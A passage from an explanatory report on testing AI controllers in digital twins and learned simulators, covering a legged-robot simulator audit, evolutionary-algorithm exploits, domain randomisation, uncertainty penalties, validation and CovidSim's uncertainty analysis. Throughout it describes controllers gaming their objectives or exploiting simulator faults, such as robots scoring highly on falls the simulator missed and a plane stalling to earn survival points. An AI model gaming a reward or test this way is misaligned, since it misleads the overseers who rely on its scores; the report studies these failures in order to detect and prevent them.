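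The largest obstacle for anyone running a digital twin is that nobody knows its worst-case error. Suppose a twin of an epidemic leaves out an event that happens on one day in 10,000. To rule out an omission of that size with 95 per cent confidence, evaluators would need about 30,000 days (82 years) of observation without the event, all in the same situation and under the same action. A health department could therefore never confirm from records alone that the error is as small as 0.0001. It would need strong independent reasons to trust the model's structure, such as well-tested physics.

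A twin in operation can correct its state whenever live measurements arrive, which stops errors from accumulating. In a test before deployment, the real city is still run by its old management, so its data cannot correct a simulated run under the new controller. The run has to rely on the simulator's own predictions for the whole horizon.

A twin can still be useful for comparing controllers. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* cites several studies of learned simulators in which simulated scores correlated meaningfully with performance on physical systems. Errors that all the candidates share will largely cancel, for the same reason that they reduce the optimiser's curse. This cancellation is most plausible when the controllers behave alike, and least plausible when only one has been trained hard inside the simulator. Even a correct ranking doesn't show whether a controller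 meets an absolute limit. If a city will accept at most one collision a year, it needs an accurate estimate of the number of collisions.

The thorough search that exposes tricks such as the parked cars is also the most likely to find the simulator's faults, as trained controllers have often done. One way to manage this conflict is to use different controllers for different purposes. Evaluators can train as strong a controller as possible and study its behaviour for signs of a wrong objective, but they should not use its simulated score as a forecast. For the controller that will go live, there is a much stronger case for choosing from a short list of candidates that stay close to familiar behaviour, even if their simulated scores are lower.

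## How controllers exploit simulator faults, and what reduces it

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) provides an unusually well-measured case of simulator exploitation. Singh rebuilt a simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot, trained walking controllers in it, and then ran them in a second simulator. The controllers had scored highly in the first simulator but fell over in every run in the second.

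### Walking controllers trained on recordings without a fall

The audited simulator, the Robotic World Model, is a neural network trained to predict the robot's next state from its last 32 states and motor commands. It then uses that prediction as input for the following step. Its developers had released their code, one trained copy and one file of recordings. Singh, working alone and mostly on a 2017 laptop, first checked that the rebuilt network gave exactly the same outputs as the released code, then trained new copies on the recordings.

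The file holds 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, recorded 50 times a second, giving 10,000 rows. The robot never falls, and a thigh touches the ground only once.

Singh built the second simulator by hand in MuJoCo, a physics engine, from the manufacturer's description of the robot. The audit's "in physics" results come from this model. Singh had no robot, and even the recordings came from a simulator. To check that walking was possible in the MuJoCo model, Singh ran the developers' own controller there, and the simulated robot fell in 1 of 80 runs.

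In a pilot study, Singh trained a controller in each of three rebuilt simulators and another in the released copy. The first three earned simulated scores of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and the fourth earned only 2.07. In MuJoCo, the three high scorers fell in all 80 of their runs, and the low scorer fell in 10 per cent. (In a larger follow-up, controllers trained in the released copy fell in 37 per cent of runs, so they were not good walkers either.)

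At most 0.2 per cent of 512 runs in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall, although the same controllers always fell in MuJoCo. Even when Singh supplied the true movements leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted it within a fifth of a second in at most 12 per cent of cases. The controllers could therefore collect rewards for movements that would have toppled the robot. They also went into conditions that the recordings didn't cover. Their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' controller, compared with 1.9 times for the controller trained in the released copy.

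The missing falls are probably only part of the explanation. The released copy also failed to predict all eight falls Singh tested it on, yet some of its controllers could walk. The rebuilt simulators had far less training data than the developers report using, and they lacked the developers' penalty for controllers that enter unfamiliar conditions.

Singh then tried to add the missing failures by generating 6 million steps of data in MuJoCo, a quarter of them from earlier controllers, many of which fell often. A simulator trained on these data had the opposite fault and produced too many falls. The developers' controller fell in 15.5 per cent of its runs there, compared with about 1 per cent in MuJoCo, and new controllers trained inside it did not walk. Singh traced part of this failure to a poor choice of scale for the data and too little training. The audit therefore shows that training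 a simulator on recordings without failures is dangerous, but it does not show that adding failures is enough to solve the problem.

Better predictions did not lead to better controllers. Singh made 18 copies of the released simulator and trained each a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original over one step and over eight steps. In 13 of the copies, most of the controllers Singh trained could not walk. The last of these tests finished in November 2026. The audit covers one robot with one gait, and nobody has reproduced it yet.

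### Why a falling robot matters for a power grid

Data from power grids, hospitals and road networks also comes mostly from normal operation, because operators work to prevent failures. A grid twin trained on ten years of data without a blackout has as little basis for predicting one as the robot simulators had for predicting falls. If a controller saved money by running power lines closer to their limits, this might look cheap and safe in the twin no matter how far the controller went.

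A simulator written from known laws has less of this problem. In the invented fishery, the growth equation allows the stock to fall to zero even if no recorded stock has done so. But people can only write in failures they know about, and real blackouts often involve several faults at once. Engineers can make a simulated robot fall as often as they like, but a grid operator cannot cause blackouts to collect data. For a large system, examples of failure have to come from physical models, other places where the failure happened, or small experiments on isolated equipment.

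### Earlier exploits

People who use evolutionary algorithms have seen this kind of behaviour for decades. These algorithms score a population of designs, copy the best with small changes, and repeat the process for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field, several about simulators.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator updated their positions in small time steps, using a simple approximation that worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors during fast movement. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the errors propelled them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Another bug threw creatures into the air when two corners of their bodies touched in a certain way.

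Later, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, to save computation. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The longer steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells out, which added energy that made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed the time-step rule and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

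Pan and colleagues' Atari experiments produced a similar case with a neural network. The game clock kept running while a plane stayed at the start of the level, so the controllers earned a high score for survival without flying anywhere.

Documented cases of controllers exploiting simulator faults are hard to find in traffic control, and it is unclear whether energy or market simulators have produced any. The parked cars are not an example, because the simulator correctly models what happens at the merge and the controller is exploiting the objective. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2023) lists exploitation of simulator faults as a cause of the sim-to-real gap in automated driving, but this is a general explanation taken from earlier work.

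The lack of cases is weak evidence that such simulators are safe to optimise against. A creature shooting into the air is obviously a bug, but if a traffic controller gains 4 per cent because simulated drivers brake a little too late, the animation looks normal and the gain looks legitimate. An exploit like this may be discovered only if somebody runs the controller in another simulator or on a real road.

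### Finding out which fault it is

Before deployment, evaluators have no real measurements of the new controller to show whether the simulator or the objective is at fault, but they can still make three checks.

**The controller should also be run in a second simulator** that is more detailed than the first or built by a different team. If the written score drops sharply there, the gain probably came from a fault in the first simulator. If the written score stays high but independent measures, such as journey time, are still bad, the objective is probably wrong.

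Evaluators should run the controller itself, so that it can react to the simulation, instead of replaying its recorded actions. When Singh replayed recorded motor commands in MuJoCo, the simulated robot drifted so far within two seconds that predicting no movement would have been more accurate. Yet the developers' controller walked well in the same model, because it could correct small deviations. Evaluators also need to run a trusted controller for comparison. Without that run, Singh could not have ruled out that the robot falls under every controller in MuJoCo.

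An easier version of this check is to halve the time step and run the same simulator again. This would probably have slowed Sims's twitching swimmers, whose speed came from errors that shrink with the step. It doesn't help when the model leaves something out, and neither does a second simulator with the same omission. If both traffic models start timing a car only when it reaches the motorway, a controller can score well in both by making cars queue on the slip road.

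One safeguard is to compare the conditions the controller reaches with those for which the simulator has been validated. Singh's distance measurements are an example. The comparison should cover combinations of conditions as well as single quantities, because a twin may have plenty of data on empty roads and on heavy rain but none on an empty road in heavy rain.

This check gives only a hint, because a controller that exposes a wrong objective may also leave the recorded range, and some exploits occur in familiar conditions. The stalled plane, for example, stayed at the start of the level, where every game begins.

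**An expert can check whether the gain is physically possible**, often by tracing where it comes from. In the swimmers' case, they would ask what supplied the energy. In traffic, they might check that the number of cars that entered the network equals the number that left plus the number still inside. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an algorithm that searched for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. Its layouts scored very high on a standard criterion, but an expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

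The expert should judge separately whether the result is possible and whether anybody wants it. One algorithm designed a lens system that performed twice as well as earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. That lens is physically possible, so the fault was in the objective, which didn't limit thickness.

| Behaviour | Could the gain occur outside the simulator? | Main fault |
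|---|---|---|
| Creatures bred for ground speed grow tall and fall over | Yes, a real tower also moves fast as it falls | Objective |
| Swimmers twitch and shoot through the water | No, the energy comes from calculation errors | Simulator |
| A lens is over 20 metres thick | Yes, in principle | Objective |
| An algorithm seeking low-energy carbon puts all the atoms at one point | No | Simulator |
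| ANYmal controllers score well and then fall in MuJoCo | Probably not | Simulator |
| ANYmal controllers stand still and ignore commands | Yes, they also score fairly well in MuJoCo | Objective |

The last row comes from a part of the audit in which Singh damaged the released simulator by compressing it. Controllers trained in the two most damaged copies stood still and so never fell. When Singh calculated the training reward from their behaviour in MuJoCo, these two copies ranked third and fourth of nine, ahead of a copy whose controllers could walk. Testing in the second simulator thus showed that the reward gave too much credit for standing still. For evaluation, Singh replaced it with a measure of how well the robot follows commands, on which standing still scores 0.069 and the developers' controller scores 0.942.

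Some cases involve both faults. In the carbon example, the physicists' energy model was both the simulator and the source of the score, so any error in it affected both. The physicists patched the model to keep the atoms apart, but the algorithm then found a solution that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Patching worked better for Sims, whose creatures eventually found many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. After any patch, evaluators have to train the controller again, because the old exploit may have hidden another one.

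### Randomising the simulator

Designers can make exploits less rewarding during training, rather than patching them as they appear. In domain randomisation, they train the controller in many versions of the simulator, with different masses, friction or delays. A trick that works only at one exact value of friction then gets little reward on average. Fisheries scientists similarly test a rule on many operating models, but domain randomisation uses the variation in training as well.

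Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, tested randomisation on two real devices. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Controllers trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the devices they failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. Controllers trained with randomisation mostly succeeded on the devices without further training.

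Randomisation takes more computing time and can reduce performance. One of the two randomised methods in the experiment concentrates on the hardest versions of the simulator, such as those with low friction, and its controllers did somewhat worse under normal conditions. A city might similarly get a traffic controller that can handle almost any kind of driver but wastes road capacity with the city's actual drivers.

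Randomising a simulator's settings, like adding noise, cannot supply something the model leaves out, such as a slip road. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the loss from training on randomised simulators grows more slowly than the length of the run, so the loss per step becomes negligible in long runs. This result gives little assurance if the real system resembles none of those simulators.

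Designers can also undermine the method when they choose the ranges. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, warns that choosing settings that maximise the simulated score can simply make the task easier. The ranges should come from measurements or from what experts consider plausible, and the team should set them before it sees which ones raise the controller's score.

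### Estimating the simulation optimisation bias

A controller trained on many random simulators can still fit the particular ones it met. Muratore and colleagues call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. It is the optimiser's curse applied to training. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the score of a controller with parameters $\theta$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$. For training on $n$ randomly drawn simulators, the bias is

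$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

The first term is the best average score on the $n$ simulators used for training. The second is the best average score any controller could achieve over the whole range of settings. The bias is never negative, and on average it shrinks as $n$ grows.

In one example of this, a person is strapped into a catapult on either Mars or Venus, without knowing which, and can only adjust the spring to keep the flight low. If they tune the spring on 30 simulated launches, they may happen to draw too many from Mars. In the example, the flight is then about 0.9 metres higher than it should be.

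Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because that would require knowing the best controller for the whole range. Muratore and colleagues therefore estimate how far a controller falls short of the best one, which is a related quantity, and use that estimate to decide when to stop training.

1. Train a candidate controller on a random set of simulators.
2. Draw several new sets. For each, start from the candidate and train it further on the new set, which gives a reference controller.
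3. Run the candidate and each reference controller in the reference's own simulators, from the same starting positions and with the same noise.
4. Use the differences in score to calculate an upper limit on the candidate's shortfall, at a chosen level of confidence.
5. If the limit is too high, start again with more simulators.

If a little extra training on a new set of simulators improves the score a lot, the candidate had fitted its old set too closely. Most of the computation in this test goes into reference controllers that nobody will use. With ten of them, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the simulated experience trains the candidate.

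The estimate can also be too optimistic, because training sometimes produces a reference controller that is worse than the candidate. The researchers had to correct for this. More importantly, the limit applies only to simulators drawn from the same range. If every simulator in the range leaves out the slip road, the estimated shortfall can approach zero while the real shortfall stays large.

### Penalising disagreement between models

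The penalty that the rebuilt robot simulators lacked relies on an ensemble, meaning several predictive models trained for the same task. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. Designers subtract the disagreement $u$ from the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $s$ is the state of the system, $a$ the action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A controller that wanders into unfamiliar conditions then loses points, even if the simulator predicts a good outcome there.

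Singh's audit measured how well this works in the released simulator, which makes five predictions at each step. Disagreement among them was a good guide to which predictions were worst. After 100 steps, or two seconds, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90. But it greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68 per cent expected if it had been accurate. The figure might be even lower on new recordings, because the simulator may have trained on the ones used in the audit.

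The understatement grows during a run, so designers cannot correct it with a single value of $\lambda$. They would have to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 one step ahead and by 31 after 100 steps. The disagreement is too small partly because the five networks share 89 per cent of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. Five networks trained separately did about twice as well, but their disagreement was still far too small. On Singh's laptop, an ensemble also took about twice as long per step as a single network and more than four times as long to train.

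Too strong a penalty causes a different problem, because the penalty becomes part of the written objective and can make that objective wrong. In the simulator trained on 6 million steps, disagreement was high everywhere, so the penalties outweighed any reward for walking. The controller learned to end each run at once to avoid further penalties, and simulated runs shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training.

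The penalty also relies on the models disagreeing where they lack data. If none of them was trained on data from a blackout, they may all confidently predict that the power will stay on.

### Barring poorly modelled conditions

Designers can also forbid a controller to enter conditions that the simulator models poorly, for example by ending a training run with a low score whenever the controller crosses a boundary. A fixed limit is easier to explain to an operator than a penalty, and it works well if engineers know where to set it, for example at the highest load at which anyone has tested a transformer.

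Users of a learned simulator usually don't know where it stops being reliable, and signals that might reveal this have performed poorly. Singh tested whether a score for physical consistency could detect when, in a simulated run, the predictions became worse than assuming no change. The signal achieved 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Resetting the simulator to the true state whenever the signal gave a warning led to about 10 per cent more error than resetting it equally often on a fixed schedule.

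A softer method penalizes uncertain plans while the controller is operating. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a controller that drafts five short sequences of actions at every step, improves each one using a learned simulator, and takes the first action of the best. Several networks estimate the long-term score that would follow each sequence, and the planner lowers a sequence's rating when their estimates differ. This takes 15 evaluations of the simulator per step, compared with 9,216 for the standard planner it replaces. On 24 simulated tasks, it could significantly improve on the controller it started from. However, the networks estimate only the long-term score, so their estimates may be similar even for a plan whose consequences the simulator gets wrong.

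Any boundary reduces performance when good options lie beyond it. It also restricts only the controller, so a storm or strike can still push a grid or road network into conditions that the designers had barred, and the controller will have no training for them.

### Improving the simulator where it misleads

The defences so far restrict the controller or vary the simulator, but they don't correct the simulator's errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes to find and correct the errors that a controller could exploit. It treats the training of a simulator as a game. One player chooses a controller $\pi$ whose simulated score is as far as possible from its real one, and the other adjusts the simulator $\hat T$ to reduce that difference:

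$$\min_{\hat T}\,\max_{\pi}\,\left|J_T(\pi)-J_{\hat T}(\pi)\right|$$

As before, $T$ is the real system and $J$ the expected written reward.

Ordinary training minimises the average error over the recorded data, so a simulator can be right 99 per cent of the time and still be useless if a controller can keep returning to the one situation the simulator gets wrong. The game gives that situation far more weight than ordinary training does. The paper proves that searching for the most misleading controller is formally an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward at each step is the simulator's error as measured by a function called a critic. Designers can therefore use existing training methods to find the simulator's worst faults, then collect real data there and retrain the simulator. In the paper's experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced errors in the regions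 that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and controllers trained only in the improved simulator came close to the best possible performance.

The method needs data from the real system under the conditions where the simulator is inaccurate. A robot in a laboratory can collect this data by trying strange movements on a soft floor, but a city would have to run deliberately odd controllers on real roads, and the simulator was meant to make such tests unnecessary.

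It also has a drawback for testing objectives, because the game counts an error only if it changes the written reward. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a simulator can safely ignore details such as static on a background television. But if the written reward is average motorway speed, the simulator can also ignore waiting time on the slip road. A simulator trained this way could predict average speed perfectly and give no usable information about the queue. Evaluators should therefore play the game on the independent measures as well, so that the simulator also has to predict journey times and queues correctly.

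### When caution hides a flawed objective

Penalties and barriers keep a controller close to familiar behaviour, so they may hide a wrong objective. Suppose a city trains its merging controller on average speed in a learned simulator with a disagreement penalty. Hardly any recorded cars stopped on the slip road in light traffic, so the models' predictions of what would follow differ. The penalty therefore discourages stopping, the automated cars merge, and journey times look fine, so the test does not show that average speed is the wrong objective.

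Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this risk is real, because reward hacking often appeared when training could search a wider range of controllers, and a penalty narrows that range. But they did not vary caution itself, so its effect is an inference from their results.

Evaluators can look for hidden flaws by training a series of controllers with progressively weaker penalties, down to none, and scoring each on the independent measures. If the scores drop suddenly at some point in the series, the three checks described above can help evaluators find out why. If the controller with the weaker penalty relies on a simulator fault, the designers have a reason to keep the penalty and improve the simulator. If its behaviour would work on the real road, they have to correct the objective, even though the controller with the stronger penalty never misbehaved.

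Keeping the penalty without changing the objective is a poor alternative, because the penalty can weaken without anyone intending it. Once the system is running, cars will sometimes stop on the slip road because of breakdowns or hesitant drivers. When the operators retrain the models on these data, their predictions of what happens next will differ less, so the penalty for stopping will shrink. A controller retrained with the updated models might then start holding cars on the slip road, long after the city approved its objective.

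## Checking that the simulator is good enough

Penalties, randomisation and second simulators limit the damage that a faulty model can do, but a city still has to decide whether its traffic model is good enough to judge a particular controller. Engineers make that decision using verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The National Academies committee on digital twins considers a twin untrustworthy without serious attention to all three. It takes its definitions of them from a 2012 report by the US National Research Council.

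| Activity | Question | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program solve the model's equations correctly? | The model as written down, the code, and test cases with known answers | A list of bugs and an estimate of the numerical error |
| Validation | How well does the model represent the real system, for the intended use? | Results from the verified code, and real measurements that played no part in fitting the model | The size of the mismatch for each quantity that matters, and the conditions in which somebody checked it |
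| Uncertainty quantification | How far could the calculated quantities be from the true ones? | Ranges for the uncertain inputs, measurement errors and known gaps in the model | A spread of results, with a breakdown of what causes it |

### Finding bugs before comparing with reality

Verification has two parts. Code verification looks for bugs, which are places where the program does something its authors did not intend. Solution verification measures how accurately a program without bugs solves the equations. Suppose infections grow continuously at a rate of 20 per cent a day, starting from one case. After 30 days, the exact answer is 403 cases. A program that updates the total once a day gives 237, while updating twice a day gives 304 and ten times a day gives 380. All three programs work as intended, but a hospital that relied on the first would expect about 40 per cent too few cases.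 An evaluator who doesn't know the exact answer can still detect the problem by halving the one-day time step, which raises the result by 28 per cent.

Ordinary software bugs have also produced some of the published findings in agent-based modeling, and researchers who tried to replicate older models almost never succeeded (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*).

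Outsiders can't check code for bugs if they can't read or run it. CovidSim, an epidemic simulator from Imperial College London, helped to turn British policy towards suppressing the coronavirus in March 2020. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Neil Ferguson, the lead author of the Imperial report that used CovidSim, as saying of the code that "it's all in my head, completely undocumented". Researchers who later ran the original version reproduced the published results exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but not on a Linux machine. Imperial has since released an updated version as open source.

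Verification should come first because a model can match real data despite a bug. Suppose a programming error stops simulated children from infecting each other at school. The simulation produces too few cases, so the modellers raise the infection rate at work until the total matches the real one. When a controller then closes the simulated schools, infections barely change, so the controller learns to leave schools open.

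A simulator should be validated against measurements that the modellers have not already used, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can match almost any record they fit it to. The result should state how accurate the simulator was and under which conditions it was tested, rather than just a pass or a fail, for example "queue lengths within 10 per cent on dry weekdays, not checked in snow".

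### A model is valid for a particular use

The committee defines validation in terms of a model's intended uses, so a model can be valid for one use but not another. Suppose a program predicts each Tuesday's traffic by repeating the previous Tuesday's, with an average error of only 3 per cent. That may be good enough for scheduling roadworks, but the program is useless for testing a ramp controller because it predicts the same traffic whatever the controller does.

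Before using a model to judge a controller, evaluators have to check how the model responds to actions. Minnesota's ramp-meter shutdown provides a good record for this. Switching off the meters in a traffic model of the area should reduce motorway volume by about as much as the real shutdown did. Few cities have such a record, and ordinary records can mislead. If operators hold cars on the ramps longer when the motorway is busy, long waits and slow traffic occur together in the data, and a model fitted to those data may predict that metering causes congestion.

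The check should also cover conditions the system has never been in, since a controller may take it there. The National Academies' definition of a digital twin requires it to predict beyond the available data, but they list verification and validation under extrapolation among the areas that still need research. They find that methods for assessing a model's fidelity are mature for some classes of model, such as partial differential equations that describe a single discipline or component. The methods are less mature for models built mainly from data and for systems that couple many components. City traffic is one of the harder cases because it couples drivers, signals and weather.

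They also note that computers often can't simulate systems at the scale on which people act. A regional twin might track traffic in one-kilometre blocks because finer detail would take too long to compute. If the controller acts on individual ramps, the twin can be accurate for every block and still not represent those ramps.

Modrakowski (2024), in *How do you validate the Digital Twin in Digital Twin-based Reinforcement learning?*, argues that nobody can derive the accuracy a twin needs directly from the accuracy required of the controller, because trained controllers are so hard to explain. Without knowing what a controller relies on, a designer can't work out how an error in the twin will change the controller's behaviour. For example, if an automated car must stay within 20 centimetres of the centre of its lane, it doesn't follow that the twin should also be accurate to 20 centimetres.

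Modrakowski's test bed shows a more indirect way to set the standard. A small physical vehicle and its digital twin run the same lane-keeping software. The physical vehicle's camera films a simulated road on a monitor, so the twin has to imitate the perspective, brightness and blur of the camera's picture. The validation measures how far apart the two vehicles are at fixed points along the route, so whether the twin passes depends on whether the software steers it the same way, not on how realistic its pictures look. The result applies only to that lane-keeping software. Another controller would need its own comparison, because it might rely on faint road markings that blur removes.

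The right measure of error also depends on the use. The committee mentions average error, worst-case error and risk-based measures. Average error may be fine for commuting times. But a model used to test a controller that could overwhelm a hospital is useless if it is wrong during the peak, even if it is right on average.

### When the twin changes after the test

The National Academies committee concludes that a digital twin has to be checked for as long as it is in use. A conventional simulator changes only when somebody edits it, but a twin keeps taking in data. The committee also notes that operators replace sensors or add cheaper ones, the physical system ages, developers revise the models, and users ask the twin new questions. The system can also drift into states far from any the developers considered when they first verified the code.

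Evidence from an objective test can go out of date when the twin is updated. Suppose a city approves a merging controller in March after 1,000 clean runs in its twin. By September the twin has been updated with six months of data, and its simulated drivers now leave shorter gaps at the merge. The March runs used a model of the road that the city no longer considers accurate. A controller that merged cars smoothly into the old gaps might leave them waiting on the slip road in the updated twin.

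An update can also make the twin worse in the conditions that matter most. If the developers refit a single number for road capacity to data from six dry months, the twin will predict ordinary days better but overstate how many cars can pass on ice. A fall in the twin's average error is therefore not enough to justify carrying an old approval forward.

The National Academies find that users of digital twins need clear information about updates and how they change the results of the checks. A city could go further and keep a frozen copy of the version used for each approval. It would then repeat the whole test of the AI's objective on every major update, with the same controller and the same independent measures. If the results on those measures changed noticeably, it would treat the approval as lapsed.

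In *Automated and Systematic Digital Twins Testing for Industrial Processes*, Ma, Younis and colleagues (2023) automated part of this work at a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden. The forge heats steel bars in a furnace with five zones of four induction coils each. Its twin calculates how the bars warm, cool and move, and a reinforcement-learning controller trains in it to set the power of the coils. Workers had relied on manual adjustment and standard recipes, which could fail when something unexpected happened.

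The check repeatedly takes two snapshots of the live production data, feeds the first to the twin, and compares the twin's prediction with the second. A growing difference indicates that the twin no longer matches the furnace, and where the difference appears helps engineers locate the fault. Ma and colleagues wanted live data because even a twin tuned well on old data can lose accuracy when production changes. They found that most published work still relied on such offline tuning.

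Snapshots can come only from conditions the furnace actually enters. In normal production the bars move steadily forward. If something goes wrong further down the line, the furnace switches to a holding mode, with less power and the bars moving slowly back and forth. The twin gets few checks in holding mode if that mode is rare, and none at untried power levels that a new controller would use. Continual validation can show that a twin still matches the present operation, but testing a controller that changes the operation requires other evidence.

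### CovidSim and the effect of uncertain inputs

CovidSim illustrates what uncertainty quantification can reveal about a simulator that governments have used. It places simulated individuals on a map of population density and lets them meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Users can add measures such as general social distancing, home isolation of suspected cases, household quarantine and the closure of schools and universities.

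The code has 940 input parameters. Many, such as those for vaccination in the early version, have no effect on a COVID-19 run. With advice from the Imperial team, researchers picked 60 to vary in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 to which the results were most sensitive. Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 would take about 1.16 billion runs, so the researchers used a method that concentrates runs where they matter most.

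1. Start with one central value for every input.
2. Try additional values, and compare the simulator's results with the predictions of a simple formula fitted to the earlier runs.
3. Keep the additional values for the input, or combination of inputs, where the formula was most wrong.
4. Repeat until the budget is spent, which here was 3,000 runs for each scenario.

They applied this to two versions of an on-off rule, which is a simple kind of controller. The rule starts social distancing and closes schools and universities when the number of new intensive-care cases in a week exceeds one threshold, and lifts these measures when the number drops below another. To compare the uncertainty that went in with the uncertainty that came out, the researchers calculated

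$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{average of } \sigma_q/\mu_q}{\text{average of } \sigma_\xi/\mu_\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ is a standard deviation, $\mu$ a mean, $q$ the predicted number of deaths at each point in time, and $\xi$ the inputs. A value of 1 would mean that the predictions are as uncertain, in relative terms, as the inputs.

| | Stricter rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Measures start above / stop below (new intensive-care cases a week) | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
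| People each case infects at the start | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Relative uncertainty of the inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Relative uncertainty of predicted deaths | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Amplification | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of the variation due to the three most important inputs | About 50% | About 67% |

Imperial's report of March 2020 predicted 8,700 deaths under the stricter rule. The new runs averaged almost twice as many deaths as the updated code gives with its standard settings, and in a few unlikely cases deaths were five or six times the number in the report. Under the looser rule, a single run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but reasonable changes to the inputs could shorten that to less than 200 days. An official who saw only the single run might think there was well over a year to prepare.

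The width of these ranges partly reflects the researchers' choices. They let each input take any value between two limits with equal probability, and set some of the limits by expert opinion. For one input they used 20 per cent either side of the standard value, but accepted that it could just as well have been 15. The amplification figure helps here because it compares the output with whatever range they chose for the input.

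To find out which inputs mattered, the researchers calculated for each one the share of the variance that it causes alone:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V}$$

Here $V$ is the total variance of the predicted deaths and $V_i$ is the part due to input $i$. Early in the epidemic, the most important input was the latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. Later, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before cases start to isolate accounted for the largest shares of the variance. This is a problem for testing an epidemic controller, because the controller works by ordering such measures. The model is most sensitive to how people respond to orders, and a government has very little data on that before it has issued any.

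The researchers also compared the predictions with Britain's recorded deaths, and neither range contained them well. Under the stricter rule, the model clearly predicted too few deaths. Under both rules, the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, presumably because the real one had begun earlier than the Imperial report assumed. Varying the 19 inputs therefore couldn't fully explain the mismatch. Some of it had to come from the scenario, such as the starting date and the thresholds, or from processes that the model leaves out. The scenario could be tuned until the curves match, but the same death record could not then serve as an independent test.

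The Imperial team never claimed that its settings would match the coming months. Its main message was that a country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. A conclusion that broad can hold despite a threefold amplification of uncertainty, but a choice between closing schools at 60 and at 80 intensive-care cases a week may not.

The ranking of two options might still hold when the predicted totals are uncertain, if the predictions for both options share most of their errors. Evaluators can check this by running both rules on the same sets of inputs and looking at the differences. Suppose that rule A leads to 10,000 deaths and rule B to 12,000 under one set of inputs, and to 50,000 and 60,000 under another. The totals are very uncertain, but A leads to fewer deaths both times. The totals do matter when there is a fixed limit, such as the number of intensive-care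 beds. A single prediction can fall below the limit even when a considerable share of the other plausible runs exceed it.

### Why agent-based models fit the data too easily

Most of CovidSim's difficulties are common among agent-based models. Larooij and Törnberg describe how critics came to see these models as expressions of the modeller's assumptions, with little connection to measured behaviour. Validation could have answered this criticism, but agent-based models are hard to validate. Tiny differences in starting conditions can produce very different runs. The number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of actors, and the number of runs needed for a full sensitivity analysis grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Modellers also tend to build each model from scratch for its own purpose, so one model's success is little evidence that the next will work.

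The most fundamental problem is that different rules can produce the same overall pattern. The school bug described earlier did this, but it can also happen in code without bugs. Suppose a town records 100 new infections a day. In model A, 60 of them happen at school and 40 at work. In model B, 20 happen at school and 80 at work. Both models fit the record perfectly. Ignoring knock-on effects, closing the schools would cut infections to 40 a day in A and to 80 in B. A controller trained in A will therefore rely on closing schools, while one trained in B will rarely do so.

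To tell which model is right, the modellers need a different kind of data, not more years of the same kind. They could use records of where each patient caught the disease, or data from a period when the town closed schools but kept offices open. Such periods are rare. If a town closed both in the same week, the modellers can't separate the two effects using its data, and other towns may differ in too many ways for their data to substitute.

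Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from the early 1970s, has the same ambiguity in social policy. Its simulated households want neighbours like themselves, and their moves produce segregated districts. Larooij and Törnberg point out that this explanation leaves out others, including structural racism and redlining, the practice of refusing loans in certain districts. If somebody used the model to test an AI system that allocates housing subsidies to reduce segregation, the system could find ways to influence where households want to live. But because the model has no lenders, the system could not discover that lenders were the obstacle.

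An evaluator who can't decide between models that fit the data can test the controller in all of them, as fisheries scientists do. In the town with 100 infections, a controller that does acceptably well in both model A and model B is a safer choice than one that does very well in A alone.

Larooij and Törnberg distinguish two ways to make a conventional agent-based model trustworthy. Modellers can carefully calibrate it against data until it is realistic, or they can keep it so simple that its mechanism clearly applies to many systems. A simple model is often enough to reveal a bad objective, but showing that a controller will not harm a particular city requires a calibrated one, and calibration is difficult.

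### Simulated people built from language models

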